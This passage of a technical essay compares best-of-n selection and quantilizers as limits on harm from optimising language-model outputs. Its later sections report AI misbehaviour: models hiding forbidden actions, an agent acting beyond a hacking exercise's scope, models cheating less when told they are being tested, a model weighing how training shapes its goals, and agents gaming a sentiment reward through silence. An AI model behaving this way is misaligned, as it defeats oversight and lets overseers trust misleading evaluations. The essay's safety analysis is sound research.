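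Because of the rounding in the second step, an extra draw can lower the win rate. Going from 100 draws to 101 increases the shortlist from one member to two and lowers the win rate from 99.0% to 98.5%. A developer can avoid this by making N a multiple of M.

Sriraman and Block prove that, compared with any better distribution, the procedure's shortfall in true win rate is at most, up to a constant factor,

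excess of the better distribution + M × the score's error rate on ordinary pairs + 1/N.

The excess is the part of the better distribution that no rule limited to a density ratio of M could reproduce. The middle term is best-of-n's limit on misjudged comparisons with M in place of n, so extra draws no longer loosen it. Only the last term depends on the number of draws, and it shrinks as that number grows.

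The 1/N term applies when the output is compared with a fresh draw from the base. Many evaluations instead compare it with a stronger model's output. For that case the paper proves only the slower rate √(M/N), because the stronger model's outputs might cluster right around the cutoff. With M = 100, reducing that term to 0.1 takes 10,000 draws.

The paper overstates how close the procedure comes to the ideal quantilizer. It states that their distributions are within 1/N of each other in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. But with M = 100 and 100 draws, the procedure is just best-of-100, which returns something from outside the top 1% of the base 37% of the time, while the ideal quantilizer never does. The figure is still about 12% with 1,000 draws and about 4% with 10,000. Neither the ceiling on cost nor the theorem about win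 rate depends on this claim, since the proofs of both work directly with the batch.

### Why not always take the 99th percentile?

If the highest-ranked actions are the dangerous ones, it may seem strange to include them in the draw. The forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* suggests sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always taking the action at the 99th percentile.

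Always taking the same position in the ranking avoids the top but concentrates the choice on a narrow band just below it, where an adversary who knew the rule would put the harm. Suppose the procedure draws 10,000 outputs and returns the hundredth best. Its rank is nearly always within a few thousandths of 0.99, and outputs at the centre of that band become about 400 times as likely as in a single draw, compared with at most 100 times for a random pick from the top hundred. With a million draws and the ten-thousandth best, the factor is about 4,000. It again grows with the number of draws, this time as the square root.

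Sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles is a milder change. It makes each output in that range about 11 times as likely, compared with 10 times when sampling from the whole top tenth, so it raises the bound on expected cost only slightly. It also eliminates any harm in the top 1%. One commenter in the thread accepts such a cut if there is good reason to think that the disasters are all at the extreme top. Without that knowledge, Taylor's second theorem supports sampling evenly from the whole top slice.

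### Tuning n instead

The strongest reply to this case is Sriraman and Block's own result that best-of-n with a well-tuned n achieves a win rate within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Their variant still requires someone to choose M, and they expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method wherever performance doesn't have to hold up as the number of draws increases. They also prove that the method of Huang and colleagues can do worse than the quantilizer on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor.

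Win rate is a reasonable measure of which answers people prefer but a poor measure of rare disasters, because an answer slightly worse than its rival and one that causes a crash each count as one loss. The worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct depend on a few outputs with very large errors, and Sriraman and Block explain that best-of-n does better under their measure because such outputs hardly affect it. The optimality result therefore gives little reassurance to someone worried about the false rumour.

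A good n is also hard to find. Schweisthal and colleagues treat the choice as a statistical problem because the best n can't be determined from the score alone. The same is true of M. But a developer who picks M = 100 and later gets ten times the computing budget can use all of it without changing the ceiling, whereas with best-of-n the obvious way to use it is to increase n, which raises the ceiling to 1,000.

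That developer could also leave n at 100. Best-of-100 has the same ceiling as the finite-sample quantilizer with M = 100, and it needs only a hundred draws. Going from 100 to 10,000 draws raises the quantilizer's win rate by only half a percentage point and makes its cutoff sharper. So the separate setting is mainly useful as protection against someone raising n, and a firm limit on n would provide the same protection with less computation.

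Limiting n or M in this way reduces performance when the score is good. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that best-of-n can keep improving with more draws if correct answers outnumber wrong ones among the highest scores. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, and the correct solution always gets the top score. Best-of-10,000 finds it almost every time. A quantilizer with M = 100 returns it at most one time in ten, however many draws it makes, because it can't make any outcome, good or bad, more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the original model.

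## The view that neither bound helps without a safe base model

The bounds for best-of-n and the quantilizer are both multiples of the base model's expected cost, so if the base model often does harm, the choice between the two procedures hardly matters. People who take this view accept the proofs but doubt that anyone knows the base model's expected cost. They also doubt the usual reason for thinking it is low, which is that the base model imitates people.

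### When the best answer doesn't come from a person

Jermyn argues against his own construction in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. His prompt specifies a good person but not which one. Most samples read as if an ordinary, decent person wrote them, someone very unlikely to take over the world and about as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Harder selection favors text from rarer simulated authors, such as a biologist having the best insight of their life, or one more capable than any biologist now alive. Jermyn fears that as selection gets harder, the model will eventually write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and extremely capable biologist.

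If one draw in 100,000 comes from such an author, and that author's plans always score in the top 0.01%, they make up 0.1% of the top 1% and 10% of the top 0.01%. A 0.0001-quantilizer would return one of them one time in ten.

This is consistent with Taylor's theorem, since 10% is exactly 10,000 times one in 100,000. Jermyn argues that if the skill that makes a plan rank highly is also evidence that no human wrote it, harmful plans will cluster at the highest ranks. That is the worst case for both quantilizers and best-of-n selection. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its base model to the extent that it is more powerful.

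A commenter on the post replied that quantilizers were never meant to make generative models safer. They were meant to be safer than systems that don't imitate anything, when the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. The commenter expected the statistical trade-off between safety and filtering to be "pretty unimportant" compared with the vulnerabilities of an unsafe training distribution. The arithmetic supports this, since cutting n from 100 to 10 lowers the bound by a factor of ten and gives up much of the benefit of selection, while using a base model that does harm once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand lowers the bound by a factor of a thousand at any n.

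Another commenter said that the guarantee fails if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the theorem requires only that the average cost under the base model be finite and small. But an outcome with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to that average, and no realistic number of samples would reveal it. Estimating the average from samples therefore requires assuming a limit on how bad a single output can be.

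### What an imitator can't rule out

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often penalise its KL divergence from a base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examine how useful this penalty is when the base model is only an imitation of trusted people.

A system can be close to a good imitation of a person without being close to the person. Suppose that a trusted trader never spreads false rumours and that a model trained to imitate the trader spreads them once in 10,000 decisions. Training tries to reduce the KL divergence of the trader from the model, which is only about 0.0001, so the imitation is excellent by that measure. A second system that spreads rumours as often as the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the trader, because it does something that the trader never does.

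Cohen and colleagues explain why even an ideal imitator would have this flaw. Their Bayesian imitator considers every computer program that could be generating the trader's actions, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and shifts weight towards the programs that predict the actions well. For every program that has predicted the trader well, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as a market closing for a new kind of reason. After that event, the longer program does something else entirely, such as maximising reward by any means. The two have made the same predictions so far, so past data cannot favour either. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the shorter one.

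When the event occurs, an agent trained for reward can act as the longer programs predict. Its divergence from the imitator is at most Δ bits over the rest of its life, because the imitator already gave that behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ). Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that some policy within this limit gets nearly the highest possible reward. Δ is the combined length of short programs for the reward, for the event and for a number that depends on the history so far, plus a constant. The formula doesn't include the amount of training data or the trader's good character. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit on divergence more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

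The result is worrying only if it is dangerous for an agent to get nearly maximal reward. Cohen and colleagues assume it is, reasoning that a capable enough agent could get the most reward by taking control of the reward signal and keeping people from interfering.

Their experiment tests part of the argument on a real model. An agent plays a teacher in a chat, the open model Mixtral plays the student, and a second program rewards the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent may diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole chat (a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, so mutual silence is a reliable source of reward. Most of the divergence comes in the first few turns, when the teacher goes quiet. After that, silence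 adds almost no divergence, because Mixtral predicts that a silent chat will stay silent. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". So the agents stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues add that the theory also needs reward-maximising behaviour to be generally simple, which the experiment doesn't show, and that nobody could run the theory's idealised imitator.

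### From trained agents to best-of-n

The gap between the trader and the imitator carries over completely to best-of-n. If the rumour always scores highest, best-of-100 with the imitator as its base spreads it about 1% of the time, though a hundred times the trader's own rate would be zero. The bound is a multiple of the imitator's rate, and the good behaviour of the people in the training data limits that rate only as far as the imitation is exact. If people never do something and the KL divergence of people from the model is ε nats per answer, the model does it with probability at most 1 − e^(−ε), which is just under ε when ε is small. For the quality of the imitation alone to guarantee a probability below one in 100,000, ε would have to be about 0.00001 for a whole answer. Developers can't check that, because the training loss they observe also includes the natural unpredictability of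 human writing.

The rest of the argument applies much less to best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is always below the natural logarithm of n, so reaching 10 nats would take more than 22,000 draws and reaching 20 nats more than 485 million. Best-of-100 makes no output more than 100 times as likely, an increase of under 7 bits. A program that searches for reward-maximising plans would surely need hundreds of extra bits, so its guaranteed share under the theorem would still be negligible after selection. But that share is only a lower limit, and a real model could give such behaviour far more weight.

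KL-limited training also amplifies outputs, but in a different way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a reward minus β times the KL divergence. This policy multiplies each output's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a rare top-scoring output can become up to about 22,000 times likelier when β is 0.1, and up to about 485 million times likelier when β is 0.05. Best-of-n can make an output at most n times likelier, whatever its score.

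The limit of n also applies to a whole output, whatever its length. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, because an agent can use all of its permitted divergence on one early switch in behavior. Best-of-n limits the total automatically if the system selects only once, from complete conversations.

The base model in best-of-n is also seldom a pure imitator. Companies normally draw the n answers from a finished chat model, which has already been through reinforcement learning. If that training taught the model to exploit its reward, the exploits are ordinary outputs of the base model. For example, if someone ran best-of-n on the 20-nat agent from the teaching experiment, the n candidates would be silent responses.

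### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the base model with one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps the hypotheses about the trusted person that remain plausible and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking the person what to do. Suppose three hypotheses about the trader are equally plausible after a market closes unexpectedly (the numbers are invented).

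| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold cash | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Sell shares | 30% | 39.9% | 48% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Spread a false rumour | 0 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.7% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

If the rumour has the top score, best-of-100 spreads it about half the time when sampling from the ordinary imitator. It never spreads the rumour when sampling from the pessimistic imitator, because one plausible hypothesis is enough to exclude it.

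With high probability, the true description of the trader stays in the plausible set forever, and the pessimistic imitator then never gives an action more probability than the trader does. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the trader. The same property would also restore the bound for best-of-n. If asking for help has zero cost, the imitator's expected cost is no higher than the trader's, so summing over n draws bounds the expected cost of best-of-n at n times the trader's.

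Nobody knows how to build the imitator for a language model. The exact version cannot be computed, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble of models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The imitator also has to interrupt people to ask for help. In theory, the chance that it asks shrinks towards zero over time, but not necessarily quickly.

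### Certifying a base by sampling

Without such an imitator, a developer can still try to measure how often the base model gives harmful answers. If each answer is harmful with probability p, then m independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^m. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So a developer who inspects m answers and finds no harm can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/m.

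After selection, the probability of harm is at most n·p, where p is the probability that a single sample from the base model is harmful. If the developer wants this bound below 0.001 with n = 100, p has to be below one in 100,000. Confirming that takes about 300,000 samples, none of them harmful.

| Ceiling on the density ratio (n, or M for a quantilizer) | Highest acceptable p | Clean samples needed |
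|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

A single harmful answer among the samples raises the requirement at n = 100 from 300,000 to about 474,000.

The developer could also test best-of-100 directly. Showing that fewer than one in a thousand of its winners is harmful takes 3,000 clean winners. Producing them still takes 300,000 draws, but someone has to read only the winners. The result holds only for the score and the n tested, whereas a certificate for the base holds for any score.

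Collecting 300,000 samples is manageable for a company whose model answers that many questions in minutes, but recognising the harm is harder. Taylor's theorem was attractive because the designer didn't have to foresee or describe what might go wrong. Sampling does require this, since reviewers can count only the harms they notice. The developer needs 600,000 samples if reviewers miss half of the harmful answers, and no number is enough if they miss an entire category, such as subtly sabotaged biology protocols.

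An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed over prompts. Suppose p is one in 100,000. If every prompt carries that same risk, best-of-100 could raise it to one in 1,000. If instead one prompt in 100,000 always produces harm and the rest never do, selection changes nothing. The bound holds in both cases, but it is a hundred times too high in the second.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study this distribution in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour, which is the p that best-of-n multiplies for that query. For a particular harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without having to sample the sentence. They take the ten highest values in a small test set and extrapolate to the highest value in a much larger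 one, using a pattern that the extremes of many distributions follow.

Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Other forecasts covered how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 where no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above one half.

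These errors matter more after selection. If the forecast probability of a harmful answer to the worst query is one in a thousand, best-of-100 could return that answer 9.5% of the time. If the true probability is ten times the forecast, it could do so 63% of the time. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. They also assumed that the test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, so their method doesn't cover users who adapt their requests to the model. Like sampling, the method needs a definition of the behaviour.

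### Rates that developers have measured

In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in 2026, did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Best-of-n selection can multiply that rate by at most n, so with n = 100 the ceiling is one in a thousand, which equals the target in the table.

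A newer model did far worse under different conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Five times this rate exceeds 1, so for this task neither bound guarantees anything from n = 5 onwards. If these runs scored highest, best-of-5 would return one of them 69% of the time.

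Selection would also come too late, because a run that breaks into a real company's system does its damage whether or not anyone picks it. The expected total harm of n such runs is n times that of one. A finite-sample quantilizer that makes 10,000 runs and returns a random one of the best 100 therefore causes 10,000 times the expected harm of a single base-model run, while its bound of 100 times covers only the run it returns. Its advantage over best-of-n exists only for outputs that do nothing until someone uses them.

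Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, all from hacking tests in which it thought the model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins to outside systems, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth elsewhere, it scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, which gives a rate of four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. But most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, so the second rate mainly reflects the choice of prompts. A developer who multiplies a rate by n therefore needs one measured on the kind of task for which the system will select outputs.

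Both bounds multiply the base model's expected cost, but for the most serious harms there is no numerical rate to multiply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", a change it attributes to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Multiplying a rating of "low" by a hundred does not give a usable limit on expected cost.

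### Models that can tell a test from real use

Certification also assumes that the base behaves the same way in testing as in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author calls the work very tentative, and it rests on a single kind of prompt. If the figures are right, someone who measured the 7% rate in testing would expect 30% of batches of five to contain a cheat, when the true figure in use would be 87%.

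cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites a related figure for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits, signs inside the model linked a belief that it was in a test to a concrete choice it made. The essay complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that, nobody knows how far to adjust a measured p before multiplying it by n.

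### Candidates that expect to be ranked

The model might also infer that its answer is one of n candidates and write to score well. As with a changed prompt, the bound is then n times the expected cost of the answers the model writes in this situation, which may differ from the ones the developer tested one at a time.

In the example of the ten investment plans, suppose the model predicts that someone will rank its plans by profit, and so proposes the false rumour 5% of the time instead of 1%. Best-of-10 then returns the rumour 40% of the time instead of 9.6%, although neither n nor the score has changed.

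There is evidence that models think about how developers will use their outputs, though it concerns training rather than best-of-n. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, was putting through standard evaluations. The model occasionally reasoned that its actions might be used as training data and so reinforce the same behaviour in later models, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. It did this unprompted, on tasks that didn't mention training. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that the same reasoning could let a model with bad goals behave well during training in order to keep those goals.

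OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, and in others it produced requests for a negative reward or for its outputs to be excluded from the training data. OpenAI has also found models guessing at what a grader rewards, sometimes wrongly. In one kind of safety test, a model can correctly recognise that it is being tested and still conclude that the grader will reward it for following dangerous instructions. This is closer to what a model would do in best-of-n if it wrote its candidates to score well with the reward model.

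None of these reports tests whether a model behaves differently when it expects to compete with other samples of itself. The two settings overlap when developers fine-tune a model on the answers that best-of-n selects. A model that reasons as GLM-5.3 did would then have a reason to care which of its answers is selected.

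## How distance from the base model should be measured

Suppose the base model is safe enough to be worth staying close to. Separate theorems show that best-of-n and the quantilizer reach high scores without moving far from the base model, but the theorems measure distance differently. The best-of-n theorem uses KL divergence, which is the average log density ratio, while Taylor's optimality theorem for the quantilizer uses the largest density ratio.

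### Matching the two methods

When no single output has a noticeable share of the probability under the base distribution, simple formulas describe both methods. Logarithms are natural, so KL divergence is in nats.

| | Best-of-n | q-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | n | 1/q |
| Average rank | n/(n + 1) | 1 − q/2 |
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | log(1/q) |

Expected cost is at most the largest density ratio times the base model's expected cost. To compare the methods fairly, one can choose q so that both have the same value in one row of the table, then compare the other rows.

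| n | Best-of-n: average rank | Best-of-n: KL | Quantilizer with the same ceiling: average rank | Quantilizer with the same average rank: ceiling | Quantilizer with the same KL: ceiling | Quantilizer with the same KL: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.875 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0.735 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 1.835 | 0.969 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 0.920 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 3.615 | 0.995 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 0.987 |
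| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 5.909 | 0.9995 | 500.5 | 368 | 0.9986 |
| Formula | n/(n + 1) | log n − (n − 1)/n | 1 − 1/(2n) | (n + 1)/2 | n·e^(−(n−1)/n) | 1 − e^((n−1)/n)/(2n) |

A quantilizer with the same ceiling as best-of-100, which is 100, has q = 0.01. Its average rank is 0.005 below the top, about half of best-of-100's shortfall. A designer satisfied with best-of-100's average rank could use a quantilizer with q ≈ 0.0198 and cut the ceiling from 100 to 50.5.

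These figures are for an ideal quantilizer, and approximating one takes many more draws. If a finite-sample quantilizer picks at random from the best 100 of 5,050 draws, its ceiling is 50.5 and its win rate is 99.00%, compared with 99.01% for best-of-100. Halving the ceiling therefore takes about fifty times as much computation as best-of-100.

Matching the two methods by KL divergence favours best-of-n. At 3.615 nats, the quantilizer has q ≈ 0.027 and its average rank drops to 0.987. Its ceiling is only 37, but KL divergence doesn't measure that advantage.

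### Harm just below the cutoff

At n = 100, 37% of best-of-n's picks fall below the 0.01-quantilizer's cutoff. The quantilizers matched on average rank or KL divergence have lower cutoffs, so a harmful output ranked just below one quantilizer's cutoff can be well above another's. Suppose the harmful outputs fill a single band of the ranking that contains exactly 1% of the base distribution. The next table gives the chance that each method returns a harmful output.

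| Ranks of the harmful outputs | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, same ceiling | Quantilizer, same average rank | Quantilizer, same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 63% | 100% | 50.5% | 37% |
| 0.98 to 0.99 | 23% | 0 | 49.5% | 37% |
| 0.97 to 0.98 | 8.5% | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| 0.96 to 0.97 | 3.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.01-quantilizer's advantage just below rank 0.99 depends on where the cutoff falls. If the harmful outputs lie between ranks 0.98 and 0.99, the quantilizer with the same average rank as best-of-100 returns them more than twice as often as best-of-100, even though its maximum probability ratio to the base model is half as high.

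### Where the KL formula comes from

For a quantilizer, every output that it can return has a density ratio of 1/q, so the average log density ratio is log(1/q).

For best-of-n, the density ratio at rank u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. It remains to find the average of log u for the winner. The winner's rank is below u with probability uⁿ, which means that the winner's rank raised to the power n is uniform between 0 and 1. The logarithm of a uniform number averages −1, so the logarithm of the winner's rank averages −1/n. The KL divergence is therefore

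log n − (n − 1)/n.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* notes that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is roughly log n, since best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution. When n is large, log n is too high by just under one nat. Lowering a quantilizer's KL divergence by one nat divides its ceiling by e, or about 2.7, so the ceiling in the matched comparison falls from 100 to 37.

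Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers used as if it were exact for any language model, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. In their example of a model with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps rising with n.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a proof that shows why the inequality holds. The proof assigns each draw an exact position in the ranking, even when many draws are the same output. The formula is exact for these positions. Going from positions to outputs discards detail, which can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. In the two-output example, each output covers half of all positions, so nearly all the detail is lost. The paper also shows that the formula is exact when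 there are infinitely many possible outputs, each with its own score, and the scores are distributed continuously.

Real models fall between these cases. If no output has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers with probabilities below one in a billion, the error at n = 100 is at most 0.00002 nats. For short answers it can be large. If the top-scoring answer is a single number that the base model gives 30% of the time, the divergence never exceeds log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, because even an unlimited search can only return that number every time. In the example of the ten investment plans, the true divergence of best-of-10 is 1.37 nats, close to the formula's 1.40.

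When outputs do repeat, Beirami and colleagues propose estimating the divergence from the base probability of the output that best-of-n returned. They conjecture that this estimate is never too low on average. They have not proved the conjecture, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

### Why best-of-n does well per nat

In their paper on BoNBoN alignment, Gui and colleagues find the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. It is the base distribution with each output's probability multiplied by e^(c·rank) and then rescaled, where c depends on how much divergence is allowed. The win rate of best-of-n is always within one percentage point of this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the formulas give 66.7% for best-of-2 and 67.6% for the optimum. A quantilizer with the same divergence has a win rate of only 58.8%. At n = 100, the win rates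 of best-of-n and the optimum differ by less than one part in a million.

The quantilizer does badly under a limit on KL divergence because it treats everything above its cutoff alike. If you move a little probability from the bottom of its slice to the top, the average rank rises and the KL divergence hardly changes, since both places start with the same density ratio. A good rule under this limit therefore keeps increasing the density ratio towards the top, as best-of-n does. Under a cap on the density ratio, you can't move probability this way because the quantilizer's whole slice is already at the cap. Best-of-n is below the cap at every rank except the very top.

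Win rate depends only on rank, so these results don't directly cover expected score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares best-of-n with the distribution with the highest expected score under a KL limit. It assumes a simplified language model that chooses each word independently of the earlier ones, and a score that is the sum of per-word scores. Under these assumptions, the two methods' expected scores converge as responses get longer. Khalaf and colleagues find numerically that Best-of-Poisson, their version with a random number of draws, also comes very close to the optimum.

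A follow-up, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), sets the density ratios of best-of-n and the KL optimum equal to find when they match exactly. They do when the score is proportional to the logarithm of the rank. On that scale, moving from rank 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score more than moving from 0.9 to 1. So best-of-n is exactly optimal under a KL limit for someone who cares more about avoiding mediocre answers than about finding the very best one.

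### What a small KL divergence allows

KL divergence averages the logarithms of the density ratios, so a huge ratio on a rare output can add very little to it, however harmful the output is. This is a problem for anyone worried about harm that the score doesn't reflect.

In each row of the next table, the base model has a tiny chance of one disaster and an expected cost of exactly 1. Another process makes the disaster more likely and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged.

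| Base probability of disaster | Cost of disaster | New probability | KL divergence | New expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1 million | 1% | 0.082 nats | 10,000 |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 1 billion |
| One in a quintillion | 1 quintillion | 0.01% | 0.003 nats | 100 trillion |

All three divergences are below best-of-2's 0.193 nats, and they shrink as the expected cost grows. But a rule that at most doubles the probability of any output has an expected cost of at most 2 in every row.

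Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If a quantity is heavy-tailed under the base, another distribution can be as close to the base in KL divergence as you like and still give the quantity as large an average as you like. As in the table, the construction gives values above some t a total probability of about c/t, so that they contribute at least c to the average, and lets t grow. The paper applies this to errors in a reward, but the theorem holds for any heavy-tailed quantity, including cost.

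They also prove a converse for light-tailed quantities, whose averages must stay close to the base model's when the KL divergence is small. A cost with a known maximum is light-tailed, but the guarantee can still be weak. By Pinsker's inequality, which Mroueh uses for bounded rewards, a divergence of d nats can raise the probability of any event by at most √(d/2). This limit is 20 percentage points at 0.082 nats. At 3.615 nats, the divergence for best-of-100, it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

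Best-of-100 is far safer than its KL divergence alone guarantees. If a harm has a one-in-a-million chance under the base model, best-of-100 returns it at most 0.01% of the time. Another distribution with the same divergence of 3.615 nats could return it about 31% of the time. For a one-in-a-trillion harm, that figure is still about 15%, so making the harm a million times rarer only roughly halves the probability that the KL limit allows.

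A limit on KL divergence does rule out some strange behaviour. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and found some so unnatural that their log probability under the chat model Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. But people usually worry about kinds of harm, such as plans that involve fraud, which a model could express in many ways. The relevant probability is the total across all those ways, which may be one in a million rather than e^(−1340).

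*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, a forum post, proposes blending a powerful model's word probabilities with a trusted model's so that the total divergence stays within a "power budget", and likens the result to a quantilizer. A commenter objects that if the trusted model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty for doing it is only the logarithm of a trillion. That is about 28 nats if the blended model is certain to stab someone, and much less if it does so only occasionally. The post concedes that its bounds on the probability of catastrophe are weak.

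Experiments have raised similar doubts about KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement in score. The paper advises against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods, partly because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gui and colleagues, who proved best-of-n nearly optimal by this measure, also doubt that it captures the drift people care about. In their experiments, some trained models with high win rates gave answers nearly twice as long as before, but the estimated divergence didn't reflect the change.

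Equal KL divergence from the base model does not justify replacing best-of-n with a trained model. Best-of-n with about 60,000 draws has a KL divergence of 10 nats and a density ratio of at most 60,000, but a model trained to the same divergence can exceed that ratio.

### Counting selection in bits

Another way to measure selection is in bits. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) takes the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved and counts how many times the full set must be halved to reach that share. If the share is 1/1,024, the selection counts as 10 bits.

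One forum objection to quantilizers builds on this idea. A q-quantilizer, the objector argues, performs about as well as a perfect optimizer whose plan must fit into log₂(1/q) bits, which is fewer than seven bits for q = 0.01. AI safety researchers had already considered restricting a powerful system's output and found it unsatisfactory, so the objector considers quantilizers a failure too.

If a plan takes k bits to write down, a base distribution of random programs produces it with probability about 2^(−k), so a quantilizer with q near 2^(−k) does at least as well. Conversely, an optimizer can use a pseudorandom generator to make a numbered list of draws from the base and output only the number of a good one. About one draw in 2^k lands in the top 2^(−k) of the base distribution, so the number takes about k bits.

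Best-of-n picks a number from a list of base draws. With a hundred draws, the selector contributes only a number from 1 to 100, or about 6.6 bits. The objection is right that this is very little, but the risk also depends on where the options come from. If all the options are draws from the base model, even a hostile selector can multiply the expected cost by at most 100. If a system instead writes its own seven-bit message to a machine, and one of the 128 possible messages causes a disaster, the system can cause that disaster every time.

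The half of the objection about random programs also fails for a base that imitates people, because a dangerous plan can be very short and still be something that almost nobody does. One reply to the objection uses the example of people who steer a robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer trained on them does better than they do, and one could describe it as an imitator of people plus a superintelligence that supplies two bits. If the base were random motor commands, nearly all of it would be twitching, and only an extremely small q would produce coffee.

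The objector also allows for a constant number of extra bits in each direction. That may be reasonable when comparing performance, but each extra bit doubles the bound on expected cost. Ten extra bits would raise a bound of 100 to 102,400.

### Choosing the budget

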